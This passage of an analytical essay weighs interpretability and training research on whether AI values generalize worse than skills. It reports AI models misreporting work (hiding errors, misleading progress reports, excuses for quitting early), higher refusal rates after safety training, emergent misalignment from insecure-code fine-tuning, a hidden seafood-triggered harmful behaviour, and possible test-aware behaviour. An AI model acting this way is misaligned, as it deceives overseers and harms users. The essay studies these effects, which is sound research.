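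They then ran the same model on a line with a different rhyme, copied its activations at the line break into the first run, and checked whether the second line took the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, so these models didn't rely on the rhyme information at the line break, even though it was present. Copying the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, so the models apparently use the activations at "fright" when they need a rhyme.

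Interventions are therefore better evidence of a mechanism than probes are. To show that a mechanism is shared, researchers should check that the same intervention has the expected effect on many different tasks.

### Skills learned in chunks

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory of how networks improve that resembles the patchwork view. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarizes it as three hypotheses: networks learn discrete units of skill or knowledge, called quanta; they learn the most useful ones first; and how often they need each one follows a power law, so they need a few quanta constantly and a great many rarely.

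Suppose the $n$th most useful skill comes up with a frequency proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, where α is greater than 1, and a network loses a fixed amount whenever it needs a skill it lacks. After it has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss it could still avoid is

$$L(n)\;\propto\;\sum_{k>n}k^{-\alpha}\;\approx\;\frac{n^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

If α is 1.1, learning ten times as many skills reduces the remaining loss by about 21 percent, whether the network goes from a thousand skills to ten thousand or from a million to ten million. Many small, sudden improvements can thus add up to a smooth curve. A patchwork should also produce the regular relationship that Ruan and colleagues found between computing power and general ability.

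Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to automatically sort its behaviour into skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law their theory requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates the improvement from longer training.

Even if the theory is right, quanta needn't be narrow. A general method of reasoning could be a single quantum, and a network able to learn it would learn it early because it is useful almost everywhere. The theory describes how networks acquire skills but leaves open whether one of those skills is a core of general competence.

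*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models perform a single skill, arithmetic, with a "bag of heuristics", and it classifies neurons by the heuristics they seem to implement. For example, one neuron favours the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and the paper assigns it two heuristics, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results with the digit pattern 005.

Such rules could replace an algorithm in the earlier example of 47 plus 85. Suppose one neuron makes answers that end in 2 more likely, another does the same for answers from 120 to 140, and a third for answers from 130 to 150. Only 132 fits all three rules, though none of the neurons carries a digit or adds a column. If models work like this, they add by a different method from the abacus and the calculator, and they may fail on sums for which they have too few rules.

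Two networks can also learn different methods for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks learn for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, so that 9 plus 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The finding is evidence against the strongest version of shared method, which holds that only one procedure can give the right answers. It matters less to premise 3, because two procedures that are correct for every input generalize equally well.

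### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Procedures that perform equally well on a training task can perform differently on other tasks. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to other things, such as cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

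They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets orbiting a sun, and recorded a sequence of planet positions from each. They rounded each of a position's two coordinates to one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, just as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data, and it could generate long orbits accurately.

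Vafa and colleagues next tested what the network had learned with an "inductive bias probe", which gives the network a little data about a new task and examines how it fills in the rest. Unlike the probes described above, this one doesn't read activations. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which together determine everything that happens next. If the network relies on the state, then after a little training on some quantity that depends only on the state, it should give similar answers for similar states.

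They created 100 small datasets of this kind and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

A second test used gravity directly. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and trained it to predict the others, which it did badly. They repeated the test with the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. For five different samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$.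 This formula doesn't contain the distance, so a planet could move ten times further from its sun without any change in the force. A simple method that was given the true state recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the test wasn't impossible.

The network's skill at predicting positions didn't extend to forces, even though both tasks depend on the same simple Newtonian law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. They also gave three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' force predictions for the other times were poor, although such models are trained on a great deal of text about Newton. However, the prompt didn't identify the ten values as forces, so the models would have had to infer this.

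The same study's results on the board game Othello are more favourable to shared mechanisms. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until they almost always predicted a legal move. When they then trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces of the wrong colour or in the wrong place but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had apparently learned as much about the board as their original task required.

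Transformers that had learned to predict moves could still use what they had learned for other tasks. After some training on whether black or white had more pieces, one such transformer was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch. Yet by the study's own measures, the first transformer had no stronger bias than the second toward treating the board as the relevant state. A poor result on the inductive bias probe therefore doesn't mean that nothing transfers.

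### Why the network missed gravity

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the network's failure in the orbit experiment to the bins. Before training, the network had no information about which bins were adjacent, such as 3,500 and 3,501. It had to learn each bin's position from data, and it learned the positions so roughly that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation. A network that represents distances inaccurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

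Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on simpler data, with exact coordinates instead of bins. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, so the networks would learn to recover from small errors. With these changes, the networks predicted orbits better than comparable networks that used bins.

The networks' internal representations depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, a probe could read off the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but it read the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). Two recent positions show how fast the planet is moving and in what direction, which is enough for Newton's method but not for drawing an ellipse.

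These results rely on probes, so they don't prove that the networks used the force or the ellipse in their calculations. They do show that an inductive bias can matter a lot, even in a world with one simple law. The amount of history a network received was enough to determine which kind of description it tended to learn.

These results also raise a problem for premise 3's claim that hard enough training tends to find the core. The networks given a long history of positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. A developer who wanted the lowest error would therefore choose a network that fits ellipses, as Kepler did. But if a passing star disturbed a planet, continuing the old ellipse would give the wrong answer, while a method based on forces could still work. Liu and colleagues suspect that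 this sort of generalization requires networks that favour simple, local mechanisms. A defender of the core view could reply that the training data contained only undisturbed orbits, so an ellipse was the best thing to learn, and that more varied data might have favoured the method based on forces.

### Do networks form the same picture of the world?

The orbit networks formed different internal representations of one simple system. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that large networks, by contrast, tend to converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their designs, data and goals differ.

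Huh and colleagues found that the representations of vision models and language models become more aligned as the models get larger, meaning that the two kinds of model arrange things by similarity in more nearly the same way. For example, an image model might place a photograph of a cat closer to one of a dog than to one of a truck. A language model aligned with it would arrange descriptions of those photographs in the same way.

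*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains what the shared model is supposed to contain. It records how much more often two events $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose cups appear in 10 percent of scenes, saucers in 5 percent, and both in 4 percent. If cups and saucers were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.5 percent of scenes. The actual rate is eight times that, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 8, or about 2.1. Photographs and captions both come from scenes in the same world, so a vision model and a language model could arrive at similar PMI values without having anything else in common.

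Critics have questioned both the measurements and what they mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that better models are more alike on only one measure, the overlap between nearest neighbours. Researchers calculate it by listing the items closest to each photograph in each of two models and counting how many appear on both lists. Two models could score high on this measure but differ in which items are far apart and by how much.

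*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a technical objection to the hypothesis. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), this objection implies that some of the apparent agreement between representations may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as representations grow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations align but argues that it makes no sense to say they converge on reality, because reality isn't a representation.

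For the asymmetry argument, alignment between models' representations mainly supports a shared target. It adds some support for a shared mechanism, since two models could agree about cups and saucers without storing them in a similar arrangement. But two models could represent the world identically even if one of them couldn't plan at all. The theorems about agents that must encode a model of their world have the same limitation.

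### A workspace that many skills can read

The best evidence that one mechanism serves many skills comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of several Claude models that Anthropic summarizes for non-specialists in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). One theory in neuroscience holds that the brain has many specialized processors that work in isolation and a small workspace that all of them can read. The study looked for something similar in language models.

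For each word a model might say, the researchers found the direction in the model's activations that, on average across a thousand texts, most increases the chance that the model will say that word now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a typical moment. They matter far more than their share of the variation in the activations suggests, which is at most a tenth.

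In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts about France, removed the "France" direction and added an equal amount of "China". The same change made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. They repeated the test with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

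Swaps also worked on concepts that a model had inferred. The model normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced the concept "spider" with "ant", it answered 6, even though neither word was in the prompt. On 50 questions of this type, swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as expected 70 percent of the time.

The model also uses the workspace across different languages. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" was active in the model's middle layers. When they replaced it with "long", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". This fits earlier findings that models do some of their processing in a form shared by several languages and close to English.

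The workspace also shows that a bag of heuristics could be part of a more orderly process. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 were active in successive layers. Heuristics might still produce each result, but the model carried out the steps in the right order and passed each result to the next step.

Much of what a model does, however, bypasses the workspace. The researchers had the model read a passage in Spanish, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while it read the question. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently had another way to track the language, which it used for writing but not for answering questions.

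When the researchers completely suppressed the most active directions, the model could still classify a text's sentiment, find answers in a passage and do well on multiple-choice tests. It became much worse at translating, summarizing, decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets, and its accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell almost to zero.

Damaging a shared mechanism should impair many unlike skills. But this mechanism is more like a whiteboard in the firm of specialists than a general problem-solver. If the dispatcher writes "China" on it, the specialists in capitals, languages and continents can all read it, but each still needs to know the answer in their own field. Wiping the board would disrupt all their work without showing that they share any expertise.

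Still, a shared whiteboard lets the firm's specialists use each other's results, which separate specialists can't do, even in combinations that nobody has tried before. This is part of what Columbus needed to plan an expedition. It provides some support for premise 3, because skills that can be combined will extend to more situations than skills that can't.

The researchers chose directions for their average effect across many texts, so it isn't surprising that the directions affect many tasks. Their method also finds only concepts with one-token names. But they checked whether other ways of representing the same concepts worked equally well. Across 90 two-step questions, swapping the part of a concept's representation inside the workspace changed the answer as expected 61 percent of the time. Swapping the much larger part outside it did so 28 percent of the time, and only 6 percent when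 they also stopped the change from reaching the workspace.

### Evidence of planning

A shared planner would work out how to reach almost any goal, as well as pass information between skills. Researchers have mostly looked for planning on a much smaller scale, in which a model chooses a word in advance and prepares for it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it meets two conditions. An internal representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to that word (backward planning). For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the model has to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a".

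Hanna and Ameisen studied how five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, choose between "a" and "an". They used transcoders, helper networks that break a model's calculations into features, most of which correspond to a single concept. The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest usually wrote "an" when it was correct, and its features for words such as "accountant" were active before it chose the article. Turning these features off made its choices worse. In models that had wrongly written "a", making the features five times as strong often corrected the mistake.

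Rhymed verse requires planning over a longer distance. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the next line. When they inserted a feature for a different word in a test with 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some plans or because the model doesn't always plan.

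The workspace study gives an example of both kinds of planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The change affected "coming" as well as the rhyme, so the model was selecting earlier words to fit the planned ending. In a small way, the planned word acted as a free parameter, because the researchers changed it and the rest of the model's processing adapted.

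Open models have given weaker and more varied results. In Ma and Rui's experiments, only Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break. Replacing the activations there with those from a line with a different rhyme changed the model's rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. Replacing only the outputs of five attention heads, which move information between tokens, worked almost as well.

Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Inserting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but had no effect on the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the Claude result, because the models are far smaller and the tools differ.

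*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports implicit planning in 23 open models. The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. Ma and Rui note that most of these models kept the crucial information at the last word of the first line. A model that stores a rhyme there has the information it needs to rhyme later, but it may not have chosen a word yet.

### Is planning shared across tasks?

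Even clear evidence of planning in verse wouldn't show that a model uses the same machinery to plan a computer program or a business. Hanna and Ameisen's results count against a shared planner in the models they studied. Their largest model planned for the word "accountant" when choosing "an" before it, but it hardly planned at all when writing couplets. When they changed the model's target rhyme, the last word often changed to match, but the words before it didn't lead into the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

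Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" and no unified mechanism. Successful planning often followed the same pattern, in which features for a planned word activated other features that prepared for it. But the preparation depended on the task, and a model that had learned it for one task didn't necessarily have it for another. They suggest that models learn to plan first for tasks that are common and important in training. This is close to the quanta model, with each kind of planning as a separate chunk.

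Ma and Rui mention other researchers' finding that a chess-playing network learned to look ahead. This is closer to what most people mean by planning, but the network played only chess, so the finding can't show whether different skills share a planner.

These results may not hold for larger models. The Qwen-3 models struggle with complex planning, so the experiments couldn't cover it, and planning improved with model size. More capable models also do much of their planning in writing, as they reason through a problem step by step. Written reasoning could help with many tasks even if planning inside the network remained piecemeal.

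Training methods might matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that failing to plan does little harm when a model is learning to predict text. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", the text supplies the correct word and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so they think it may face more pressure to plan. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved programming. This could be because the training strengthened a planner common to both, but a general habit of checking each step would explain it too.

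## Whether values generalize worse than skills

Trained networks seem to contain some mechanisms that many skills share and a great many that serve only one. If competence is mostly a patchwork, defenders of the asymmetry argument can't rely on their stated reason for expecting abilities to generalize better than good behaviour. But they have another reason that doesn't depend on competence having a core.

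### The parity claim

According to the parity claim, skills and values generalize about equally well, because a trained system can use either in a new situation only if it has already learned something similar. For example, an AI assistant that had worked only in hospitals and then moved to a shipyard could still draw up a rota, but it would know nothing about cranes. Likewise, it still wouldn't lie to the people it works for, but it might not see that faking a weld inspection is as bad as faking a blood test.

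If values generalized as well as skills, AI would be less dangerous, because a system that behaved badly in a new situation would often be incompetent there too. Some danger would remain, though. Suppose a system is competent in half of all new situations and well behaved in half. It is both competent and badly behaved in a quarter of situations if the two are unrelated, and in none if they always occur together. If a core of general competence made it competent in 90 percent of situations, while its values stayed the same and were still unrelated to its competence, the quarter would rise to 45 percent. Parity between values and skills therefore helps most if both fail in the same situations, which a patchwork does not guarantee.

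### Feedback instead of a core

A defender of the asymmetry argument can drop the claim that competence has a single core and argue from training feedback instead. Almost any training task rewards competence, even one that the developers set up wrongly. If they mean to train a network on weather records and accidentally give it the Spanish Wikipedia, it still learns something useful. A model that cheats on a badly guarded coding test gets practice at finding weaknesses in software. Such mistakes don't make a system kinder, and if graders prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training teaches it to flatter. A system that really cared about people might even score slightly worse on ten million calculus problems, because it would sometimes stop to consider whether it should be doing something else.

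The difference between values and skills continues after training. Suppose that, by chance, most of the logarithm problems in a model's training data had answers beginning with 2. The model learns to calculate logarithms, but it also acquires a strong bias toward 2 as the first digit. Later, it gets the first digit of a logarithm wrong while simulating a suspension bridge, and the simulated bridge behaves absurdly in a storm. The model traces the fault to its bias and corrects for it next time, without its developers having to notice the problem.

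Suppose the developers wanted to teach the model kindness, but the graders also gave high marks to answers that made people depend on it, so the model came to value both. If it later notices that it likes making people dependent, it won't get the kind of evidence of a mistake that an engineer gets when a bridge collapses. It might drop the desire for dependence, drop the kindness, or blend them into something new, and its existing values will determine which. It might instead want to have whatever values its developers intended, but only if training had instilled that desire accurately and strongly enough to override the others.

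People show the same difference. Someone whose heart races before a math exam, as an ancestor's did at the sight of a tiger, tries to calm down because panic hurts their performance. But people who use contraception don't usually see it as a mistake to fix, even though it defeats the "goal" of natural selection.

Values could generalize worse than skills even in a pure patchwork with no core. Suppose a system has 1,000 completely separate skills, and 200 of them contain a fault. Each time it uses a faulty skill, there is a 30 percent chance that something goes visibly wrong and the system repairs the fault. After it has used every skill ten times, about 6 faulty skills remain (200 × 0.7¹⁰). If the system also starts with 200 faulty values and nothing ever exposes them, all 200 remain.

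The calculation depends on the 30 percent, which assumes that mistakes become apparent in practice, that the system is competent enough to trace them, and that it remembers the fix. A chatbot that forgets each conversation fails the last condition unless it keeps notes. The first condition often fails too. Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that a chess program or a proof checker can judge each attempt perfectly, but nothing comparable exists for moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy or running a business.

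People make some progress in such fields anyway. Byrnes attributes this to "discernment", a sense of whether ideas fit together, which works in any domain and improves with use. Mathematicians built most of their subject this way, long before computers could check proofs. Byrnes thinks the objection that fields without clear tests are in a terrible state is partly true but greatly overstated. If he is right, a system that corrects its own mistakes in hard-to-test fields needs something fairly general after all. This core would be smaller than the one in item 22, because it would have to recognize errors but not account for all competence. In engineering or computer security, where a failed attempt is usually obvious, separate skills and quick feedback could be enough.

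### Judging an outcome and bringing it about

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), claiming that a system's values should extend further than its skills because judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. His first evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to make a chatbot helpful. People compare the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Millidge, reward models are often much smaller than the main model and easier to train. Some are a single layer of weighted sums on top of the main model.

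Byrnes disagrees with much of this but gives a clear example of the main point. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes making one. If people can give an AI their preferences at all, they can include preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. The AI could also ask whenever it was unsure.

The evidence from reward models is weaker than it looks. A single layer is enough to produce the reward score because the large network beneath it already represents most of what the judgement requires. Values may therefore need little extra machinery once a system is competent, but the range of cases a reward model can judge well then depends on the competence of the underlying network. A reward model may also be easy to train because it has learned something easier than intended, such as giving high scores to long, confident answers.

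Judging is not always easier than doing. Many people can write a program that handles passwords, but very few can be confident that no one will ever break into it. Predicting whether a new technology will do more good than harm over fifty years is as hard as any prediction in science.

Millidge's argument is strongest as a claim about knowledge. A language model learns to predict the world, including people, so a competent model will understand what people want, and this understanding should improve as its other abilities do. But alignment also requires the model to act on human preferences, and a model could understand them perfectly yet use that understanding only to predict people.

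### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Developers could try to make a machine work out people's values by watching what they do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simpler explanations is not enough to do this, although Solomonoff's method, which uses that preference to identify patterns, suggests it might be.

They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which measures how much the person values each outcome, combined with a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and blunders. The machine sees only the behaviour, $\pi$, and looks for a pair that would produce it:

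$$p(R)=\pi$$

Take a man who buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Most people would say that he wants money and overestimates his chances. Three stranger explanations fit his behaviour equally well:

- He wants nothing, and his planner is a fixed set of habits.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he plans perfectly.
- He wants the opposite of what he does, and he always chooses the worst option by his own standards.

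Asking him doesn't settle the matter, because his answer is one more piece of behaviour that all three explanations reproduce.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either. Each strange explanation needs only the shortest program that reproduces his behaviour, plus a few fixed instructions. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so the strange explanations are within a constant of the shortest possible length. The ordinary explanation also has to distinguish what he wants from the mistakes he makes. His behaviour doesn't contain this information, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the ordinary explanation is probably longer. If it takes 1,200 bits and a strange one takes 1,010, Solomonoff's prior gives the strange one 2¹⁹⁰ times the weight.

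When a machine predicts digits, a wrong theory usually leads to a wrong prediction eventually. Here, all the explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no amount of data can show which is right. The machine must also assume something about which actions are mistakes. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and seldom notice because they largely agree on them.

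This difference between learning facts and learning values is real whether or not competence has a core. But it concerns what an observer can infer about someone's preferences, not which values a machine acquires in training. Developers may also have a way around the problem. How people would describe the lottery player is a fact about people, and a language model can learn it from text as it learns other facts. If a machine aimed at whatever people would say they want, data could identify its target.

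What people say they want depends on what they believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses the problem that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable. Suppose an AI writes a faulty program and hides the error messages, and the evaluator gives it full marks. If the AI treats the marks as an accurate judgment of its work, it learns that people like hidden errors. The paper proposes modelling what the evaluator believes about the AI's behaviour. If the model includes her belief that there were no errors, the AI can infer that she wants working software. Such a model provides some of the missing information about the planner, but it has to be accurate.

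### Autonomy and supervision

Byrnes traces part of the dispute to the kind of AI each side has in mind. The optimists think of a system that people keep watching and correcting, as they do with chatbots, while the pessimists think of one that works alone for a long time and changes its own circumstances.

Byrnes describes discovery as a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the ones that work and build on them. He therefore objects to Pope's account, which attributes the rise of human abilities to how much people can teach one another. Byrnes thinks that transmission alone would spread nonsense as easily as knowledge, so progress also requires people to reject bad ideas. Early in 2025, he thought that publicly available AI models couldn't yet run the whole cycle to any significant degree, mainly because they couldn't make lasting corrections to their knowledge.

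The cycle matters for alignment because each round creates options that didn't exist when the system acquired its values. Byrnes illustrates this with Ev, a fictional demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them a powerful ability to learn and sensible drives such as hunger, an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tested them in Africa, saw that they behaved as she intended, and left them alone. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

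Byrnes prefers this story to the usual comparison with natural selection because Ev resembles an AI developer, who designs a system's rewards and then lets it learn. The humans' drives still work, but the humans have built a world in which those drives lead to behaviour that Ev would never have expected. It is less clear whether she should be disappointed. Other writers point out that people still have children and haven't gone extinct, and Byrnes admits that the answer depends on exactly what she wanted.

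Developers don't have to leave an AI unsupervised for 100,000 years. If they review each new idea before the AI acts on it, they can tell it what they think of the options the idea creates. Byrnes is happy with how people use current models for this reason, but he expects people to build systems that run the whole cycle without people. He also thinks supervision has a limit, because an AI that simply follows human preferences would help with research he considers reckless, such as government-funded work on dangerous viruses. An AI that tried to change people's minds about such research would need good judgement from a source other than their preferences. He is mostly pessimistic, though not confident.

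Evidence from current models mainly covers behavior that people can supervise. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that people can still understand what these models are doing by reviewing it directly. Supervision already seems weaker on very hard tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models writing extremely misleading reports on such tasks and making nonsensical excuses for stopping early. This evidence is informal and comes mostly from one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but it is what one would expect if training rewarded work that looked finished to graders who couldn't easily check it.

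### Bad behaviour spreads from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a language model to do one bad thing often changes its other behaviour too. They gave a well-behaved model a small amount of extra training on computer code with security vulnerabilities. The model went on to deceive users, give malicious advice and sometimes praise the Nazis, none of which was in the extra training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. If values were a patchwork of separate habits, the extra training should have left the model's other behaviour unchanged.

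Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) that he favors the explanation that extra training changes the character of the assistant the chatbot plays. On this account, an assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise honest and kind would be unlike almost anyone in the text the model first learned from. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar, so it is easier for the model to adopt. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model's reasoning sometimes included a statement that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

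Soligo (2025) tested the idea that the general solution is easier to learn. Training on a mix of bad medical advice and good advice on many other subjects failed to confine the misbehaviour to medicine, but penalising any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine worked. The model could therefore learn the narrow habit, but needed the penalty to do so. The general solution was more stable and reduced the training error more efficiently. Soligo also compared the internal changes in different misaligned models. The directions that represented misalignment had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

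Evans and his colleagues have used similar directions, called persona vectors, to control a model's character. They take the difference between the model's activations on examples that show a trait, such as flattery or malice, and its activations on examples that don't. Adding this difference to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Evans warns that this method lets researchers control a trait but doesn't explain the model's whole conception of it.

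These results are hard to reconcile with the premise that alignment has no simple structure for training to find. A single internal direction can affect behaviour in medicine, programming and politics at once, which resembles a core more closely than anything researchers have found for planning. But training can find a simple structure for malice as easily as one for kindness. Soares may be right that no attractor well pulls values towards the ones developers prefer, if there are many wells and most of them lead to values developers don't want.

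The character a model settles on can also be hard to foresee. In another of Evans's experiments, the training data contained 90 innocuous facts about someone's life, such as favourite music and soup. Each fact fits many people, so a reviewer who read them one at a time could have approved them all, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The trained model gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data.

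Sometimes the new behaviour spreads to some topics but not others. Evans and his colleagues trained a model on recipes that included something poisonous if they contained fish or seafood and were otherwise normal. When someone asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The bad behaviour had spread from recipes to advice about making money, but only for questions involving the sea, so a safety test without such questions would have missed it.

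Values can even spread through data that seems unrelated to them. Evans's team taught a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any associated with owls. Another model trained on the remaining numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models started as copies of the same model, so the numbers probably carried some trace of that model's weights.

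### Good behaviour spreads too

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, examines whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. The researchers described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, such as law, education and engineering. In one, a warehouse manager with 50 minutes until an important visit wants to update the software on 620 robots to make their lights look brighter. A good answer finds a safer way to impress the visitors, or updates only a few robots and explains the remaining risk.

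These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning. A second model received the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone. The researchers compared the two models on 53 independently designed tests of alignment and benefit to users. They also trained another model, for which the 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health, and tested it on other subjects.

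| Extra training | Tests | Better than ordinary training | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve fields | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19 (not about health) | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

Training a model only to give careful medical answers raised its score from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1 on a test of whether it avoids cheating at impossible coding tasks. When the researchers used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. So the benefits came from the rewards and not just from the unusual conversations.

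This is broad transfer. When Huan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its skills improved mostly in related fields, such as science and programming. The two experiments measure different things, so they don't show that values spread further than skills. But they also don't support the idea that good behaviour stays limited to the situations it was trained in.

Some of the improvement may be caution. The model with all fifteen traits refused 2.7 percent of ordinary requests, compared with 1.5 percent for the other model, and 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused. It may also have learned to behave well when it suspected a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used real conversations with users, and the model improved on 14 of them, by 3.6 points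 on average. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain on real conversations may be smaller only because those tests left less room for improvement, or because the model recognized the artificial tests and behaved better on them.

The training also seemed to protect the model from emergent misalignment. Further training on bad medical advice lowered its score on a general misalignment test by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. Both became much worse at medicine, so the first model still learned to give bad medical advice but generalized less from it. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the comparison model had no reinforcement learning of any kind, so a long course of ordinary training might have given the same protection.

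Scores on alignment tests look more like a patchwork. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between tests was only 0.107, and the first principal component accounted for 28 percent of the variation. Both figures are far lower than those Ilić and Gignac found for ability tests. But all the models came from one developer, and a narrow range of models weakens correlations even when the tests share a cause. The training experiment is better evidence of what spreads, because it changed one thing and measured the effects.

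### Spreading widely and spreading as intended

Emergent misalignment and the beneficial-behaviour experiment both show that values can generalize broadly, which counts against the parity claim's view that habits stay close to their training. But alignment requires values to generalize in the way developers intend, and broad generalization can make a mistake worse. If a model generalizes readily, a fault that would otherwise only make it write bad code may also make it give malicious advice in conversations that no one thought to test.

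Unplanned generalization is less of a problem for skills than for values. If practice in mathematics also makes a model better at programming, developers are usually pleased. An unplanned change in values, however, can be good or bad.

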